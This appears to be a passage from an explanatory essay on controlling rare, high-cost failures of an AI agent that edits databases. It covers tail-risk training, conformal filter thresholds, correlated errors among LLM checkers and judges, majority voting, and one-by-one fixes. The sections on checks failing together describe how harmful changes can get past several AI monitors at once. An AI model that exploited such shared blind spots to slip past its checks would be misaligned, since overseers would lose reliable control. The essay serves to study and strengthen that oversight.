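The two trained models score almost the same in the last column, which is close to an ordinary average. In the worst fifth of continuations, though, the model trained on the worst 90% is nearly three times as toxic as the other. Training on the worst outputs can also lower ordinary performance. When the task was to write positive movie reviews, training on the worst 10% instead of the worst 90% raised the average score of the worst fifth from 0.29 to 0.66, but lowered the average of the worst 80% from 0.89 to 0.79. That drop may be due to chance, because results varied so much between runs.

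Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, propose comparing whole distributions of harm. Their condition is that for every level of harm x, the new model's chance of exceeding x should be no higher than a reference model's. (Schwarzer and Niekum's training, by contrast, aims at a tail that is easier to forecast, which need not be thinner.)

All such training depends on harmful outcomes occurring in the training samples. If the agent wipes the database once in ten million tasks, there is a 90% chance that a million sampled tasks will include no wipes. Training on the worst 10% could still help if the cause of the wipes also causes milder and more common mistakes, but Liu and colleagues did not measure failures anywhere near that rare.

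### Setting a filter's threshold

A company that can't retrain its model can filter the model's answers instead. *Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2025) describes how to choose the filter's threshold.

1. The model writes several answers to each of a random sample of prompts. People rate the harm of each answer, and so does a cheap scoring program.
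2. For each possible cutoff on the program's score, the analyst looks at the answers below the cutoff and records the highest human rating for each prompt.
3. The analyst averages these ratings over the worst 10% of prompts, for example, and adds a margin for sampling error.
4. The company raises the cutoff as far as it can while this figure stays below its target.
5. In use, the model keeps writing answers to a prompt until one scores below the cutoff.

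If the sample is large, the average harm in the worst 10% stays below the target with 95% confidence. This holds even if the program's scores match the human ratings poorly, but the model then has to write more answers.

Chen and colleagues tested the method on 10,000 prompts and met their targets for the worst 50%, 25% and 10%. But their "human" ratings came from another toxicity classifier, so the test provides little evidence about real raters.

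The guarantee also assumes that harm scores have an upper limit. Suppose the scale runs from 0 to 1 and a database wipe scores 1. If the agent wipes the database once in ten million tasks, the wipes add at most one millionth to the average of the worst 10%. The company could therefore meet its target even if the agent wiped the database as often as before.

The prompts in use must also come from the same population as the sample. *Adversarially Robust Control of Conditional Value-at-Risk via Rockafellar-Uryasev Conformal Inference* (2026) addresses this with a threshold that changes over time, and tests it on text in which highly toxic content becomes more common. But because the threshold adapts to past losses, it can't protect a company from a first loss large enough to close it.

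### Checks that fail together

If two checks each miss 1% of harmful changes and fail independently, as in the earlier example, together they miss only 1 in 10,000. Suppose instead that a tenth of each check's misses have a cause that defeats both checks, such as an ambiguous sentence in the company's refund policy. That cause alone lets through 0.1% of harmful changes. If the remaining misses occur independently, both checks miss another 0.9% × 0.9%, or about 0.008%, which brings the total to about 1 in 900. A third check with the same weakness would reduce this only to 1 in 1,000, whereas three independent checks would miss one in a million.

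Engineers call this common-cause failure. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a general formula for it. If two checks have miss rates p₁ and p₂, and the correlation between their misses is ρ, the chance that both miss is

p₁p₂ + ρ · √(p₁(1 − p₁) · p₂(1 − p₂)).

The table applies it to two checks that each miss 1%.

| Correlation | Harmful changes that get past both |
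|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 0.1 | 1 in 920 |
| 0.26 | 1 in 370 |
| 0.36 | 1 in 270 |
| 1 | 1 in 100 |

Researchers had 15 open models judge whether claims were true, and read each model's judgment from its internal activations. On average, errors had a correlation of 0.36 for two models from the same family and 0.26 for models from different families.

Choosing a second model from another family hardly reduced shared mistakes in this experiment. Both models accepted 9.8% of false claims when they came from the same family, and 8.9% when they came from different families. With another way of reading the activations, mixed pairs did slightly worse than same-family pairs. But these models made so many errors that many would have coincided by chance. If each check missed only 1% of false claims, nearly all the joint misses would come from the correlation between the checks' errors, so lowering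 it from 0.36 to 0.26 would reduce joint misses by about 27%. Halving one check's miss rate would reduce them by about as much. Gorbett and colleagues did not test checks this accurate, so the correlation between such checks could be quite different.

They also found a way to detect some shared errors without knowing the right answers, by asking each model about two opposite claims. A model that agrees both that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is more than 72 must be wrong about one of them. The company could ask both checkers whether a database change matches the customer's request, then ask separately whether it contradicts the request. If both checkers answer yes to both questions, they share an error. Passing this test doesn't show that the checkers are independent, because two models can give consistent answers that are wrong in the same way.

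### Votes and second reviewers

Different models often make the same mistake. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from random choice. More accurate models made more similar errors, even when they came from different developers. In forecasting, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of three models, while the usual range among human forecasters is 0.1 to 0.3.

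Shared mistakes make voting much less useful. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence follows from another, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39. By the formula used earlier for test emails written from one template, the nine votes were equivalent to 9/(1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2, independent votes. Adding more judges with the same average correlation could not raise that above 2.6.

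All nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items. Independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. When the panel was unanimous, it was wrong 9% of the time. Some of these errors may be debatable, because the test deliberately included items on which people disagree. Still, the best single judge roughly matched the panel on one dataset and beat it on two others.

A majority vote can discard a right answer. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models was right on 98.4% of questions, but their majority vote was right on 84.3%. The best single model was right on 90.5%.

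When a miss does far more harm than a false alarm, the company can let any one check stop a change instead of taking a vote, but more checks then usually mean more false alarms. If 15 checks each wrongly and independently stopped 1% of good changes, together they would stop about 7,000 of the agent's 50,000 database changes a year. The number would be lower if the false alarms were correlated, but that correlation would probably also make the extra checks less useful.

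The correlation between pairs of checks doesn't determine how often all of them fail. Suppose three checks each miss half of all attacks, and any two of them both miss a quarter. All three might miss the same quarter, or there might be no attack that all three miss. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) reports that 67 models all failed on 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2%, about 2.5 times the rate predicted from their pairwise correlations. No method of choosing among the models' answers could have solved those problems. The factor of 2.5 is uncertain because it is based on only 17 problems, and its 90% interval is 1.7 to 3.4.

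A second reviewer can still help. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) used 150 errors planted in programs, tutorials and presentation scripts that Claude Opus 4.6 had written. Two reviews by Claude Opus 4.6 found 64 of the errors, while one review by that model and one by GPT-5.4 found 85. Two statistically independent reviews with the same individual detection rates would have found about 96. The gain may also come from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer, rather than from using two different models. On a slightly smaller set of 145 errors, two GPT-5.4 reviews found 76 and the mixed pair found 82, a difference that could be chance.

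### Fixing failures one at a time

Another way to lower the failure rate is to fix each failure after it happens. *What's Hard About Long Tails?* argues that this can't work when most of the risk comes from rare failures, because they differ in kind. Its example is a fire insurer with $2.5 million in monthly revenue. Claims reach N million dollars about once every N^1.5 months, which means about $5 million in one month a year and $25 million in one month a decade. After each big fire, the insurer finds a way to prevent others like it. Within a few decades it has eliminated 95% of fires, but the once-a-century fires have different causes. The post calculates that the expected loss is still infinite, as it was at the start.

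The figures in the example don't imply an infinite expected loss. If months with claims of at least $N million occur once every N^1.5 months on average, the tail exponent α is 1.5 and the mean is finite. With a minimum of $1 million a month, claims average $3 million a month. Preventing the claims in every month that totals less than $25 million would remove 80% of the expected claims and make the insurer profitable. The post's conclusion holds only if α is 1 or less.

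How much such fixes help therefore depends on the tail of the loss distribution. Suppose the agent makes 1,000 mistaken database changes a year, the losses follow a Pareto distribution with a minimum of $1,000, and the company eliminates the 99% of mistakes that cost least.

| α | Expected yearly loss before the fixes | After |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | $2 million | $200,000 |
| 1.5 | $3 million | $650,000 |
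| 1.15 | $7.7 million | $4.2 million |
| 1.1 | $11 million | $7.2 million |

In every row, failures fall from 1,000 a year to 10, but at α = 1.1, about two thirds of the expected loss remains.

Readers of the post objected that an insurer can't owe more than its policies cover, so the infinite tail doesn't exist. The author replied that long-tail problems mostly come from large numbers of unrelated rare events, each with limited consequences. The post illustrates this with a self-driving car that has 100 subsystems. If any six can interact to cause a failure, there are 100⁶, or a trillion, places for failures to occur. (Counting each group of six only once gives 1.2 billion, which is still far too many to fix one by one.)

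The same problem could arise with the agent. Suppose it fails in 1,000 ways, each once in ten million tasks. The company sees about 100 failures a year, nearly all of different kinds. If it fixes every kind it has seen, it will still have about 90 failures the next year. If all 100 failures had one cause, a single fix would remove them.

Another objection is that many failures may be possible but unlikely. One reader pointed out that real self-driving cars tend to fail in simpler ways, such as classifying a woman holding a bicycle as a woman riding one. Another argued that large technology companies build extremely complex software by fixing bugs as they appear. The author replied that this software is full of bugs, and that the companies would have been sued out of business if even one bug in a hundred had killed somebody. The reply implies that fixing bugs one at a time works well enough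 when each bug does little harm.

A fix can also cover failures that nobody has seen. For example, a program that rejects changes to other customers' records will stop every mistake of that type, whatever caused it. The post's argument applies mainly to narrow fixes, such as teaching the agent to recognize one misleading email, which may do nothing about the next.

### How many fixes a narrow job needs

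*The Architecture of Errors* (Arbuzov, Mosbacker and colleagues, 2026) argues that no finite list of fixes can cover everything people might ask of a language model, but that a fairly short list can cover most errors in a narrow job with fixed tools, users and rules.

Arbuzov and colleagues' proof of the negative claim assumes an endless series of failures in which any finite list of fixes that covers the earlier failures misses the next one. From this it follows almost immediately that no finite list covers them all. The proof doesn't show that any real domain has such a series, as they acknowledge. It also concerns kinds of failure, not how often they occur, so the uncovered kinds could together have a tiny probability. That would be reassuring if losses were limited, but not if one of those kinds destroys the database and every backup.

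For a narrow job, they estimate how many fixes are enough. If the job has C kinds of error, and the company wants to reduce the error rate from e to ε, it needs about

C^(1 − ε/e)

fixes, starting with the most common kinds. With 17 kinds of error, 10 fixes remove 80% of errors and 13 remove 90%. Removing 99% takes all 17, so even under this formula, a large reduction requires a complete list.

The formula assumes that the number of kinds of error is finite, that each fix completely removes one kind, and that the m most common kinds cover a share ln m/ln C of errors. Arbuzov and colleagues call these modeling assumptions. Their evidence comes from published collections of errors. One collection sorts the errors of 83 models into 17 categories. In another, two categories account for 86% of failures on a programming test.

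Such categories can include many different faults. The larger of those two, "AssertionError", usually means only that a program gave the wrong result, which could have many causes, so one fix is unlikely to remove them all. Arbuzov and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has measured how well the published categories match the underlying kinds of failure.

Some broad fixes exist. Giving a model a program to do its arithmetic raised its score on a set of difficult word problems from 20.1% to 61.5%, and the remaining errors came from misunderstanding the problems. Restricting the tokens a model can choose can make an invalid output format impossible rather than just less likely.

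The most serious problem for the company is that the formula ranks kinds of error by how often they occur, so a database wipe would be fixed last. Arbuzov and colleagues also assume that new kinds of error become much harder to find as the list grows. They estimate that finding five more kinds takes about 15 times as many observed failures. If the company recorded 1,000 failures in its first year, it would need about 15,000 in total, which would take another 14 years at the same rate.

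The estimate also applies to each difficult decision, while the company cares about whole tasks. If a task involves 50 such decisions and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of going wrong, about 5% of tasks contain an error. The theory is untested on agents. A new product or tool can also add kinds of failure that the old list doesn't cover.

### What remains as use grows

Suppose better training and checks make database wipes ten times rarer. A tenfold rise in use cancels the improvement.

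| Failure rate | Tasks a year | Expected wipes a year | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 million | 1 million | 0.1 | 9.5% |
| 1 in 100 million | 1 million | 0.01 | 1.0% |
| 1 in 100 million | 10 million | 0.1 | 9.5% |

If use doubles every year, this takes about three years and four months. Over ten years, the improved agent would handle about a billion tasks and wipe the database about ten times. The original agent, handling a constant million tasks a year, would wipe it once.

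The company also can't easily confirm that wipes have become ten times rarer. By the rule of three, showing a rate below 1 in 100 million takes 300 million tests without a wipe, which would cost $30 million at 10 cents each. At the present volume, the improvement saves an expected $450,000 a year. Backups that work 19 times out of 20, and reduce the cost of a wipe from $5 million to $2,000 when they do, would save about $475,000 a year, and the company can test them by restoring a copy. Doing both would lower the expected loss from $500,000 to about $2,500 a year.

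Lowering the failure rate is the better investment when losses are limited, frequent and reversible, as with misdirected replies that each cost $20 to correct. Making them ten times rarer saves $18,000 a year at a million tasks and $180,000 at ten million. If use then grows from one million tasks to ten million, the annual cost of corrections returns to $20,000, but the company is handling ten times as many emails.

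A cap would add little here, because each loss is already small, and the agent can't do its job without sending replies. The company can also measure the improvement in ordinary use, since a month of email should contain about 8 misdirected replies instead of 83. If the new training or filter doesn't work, the company will know within a month, after spending about $1,700 on corrections.
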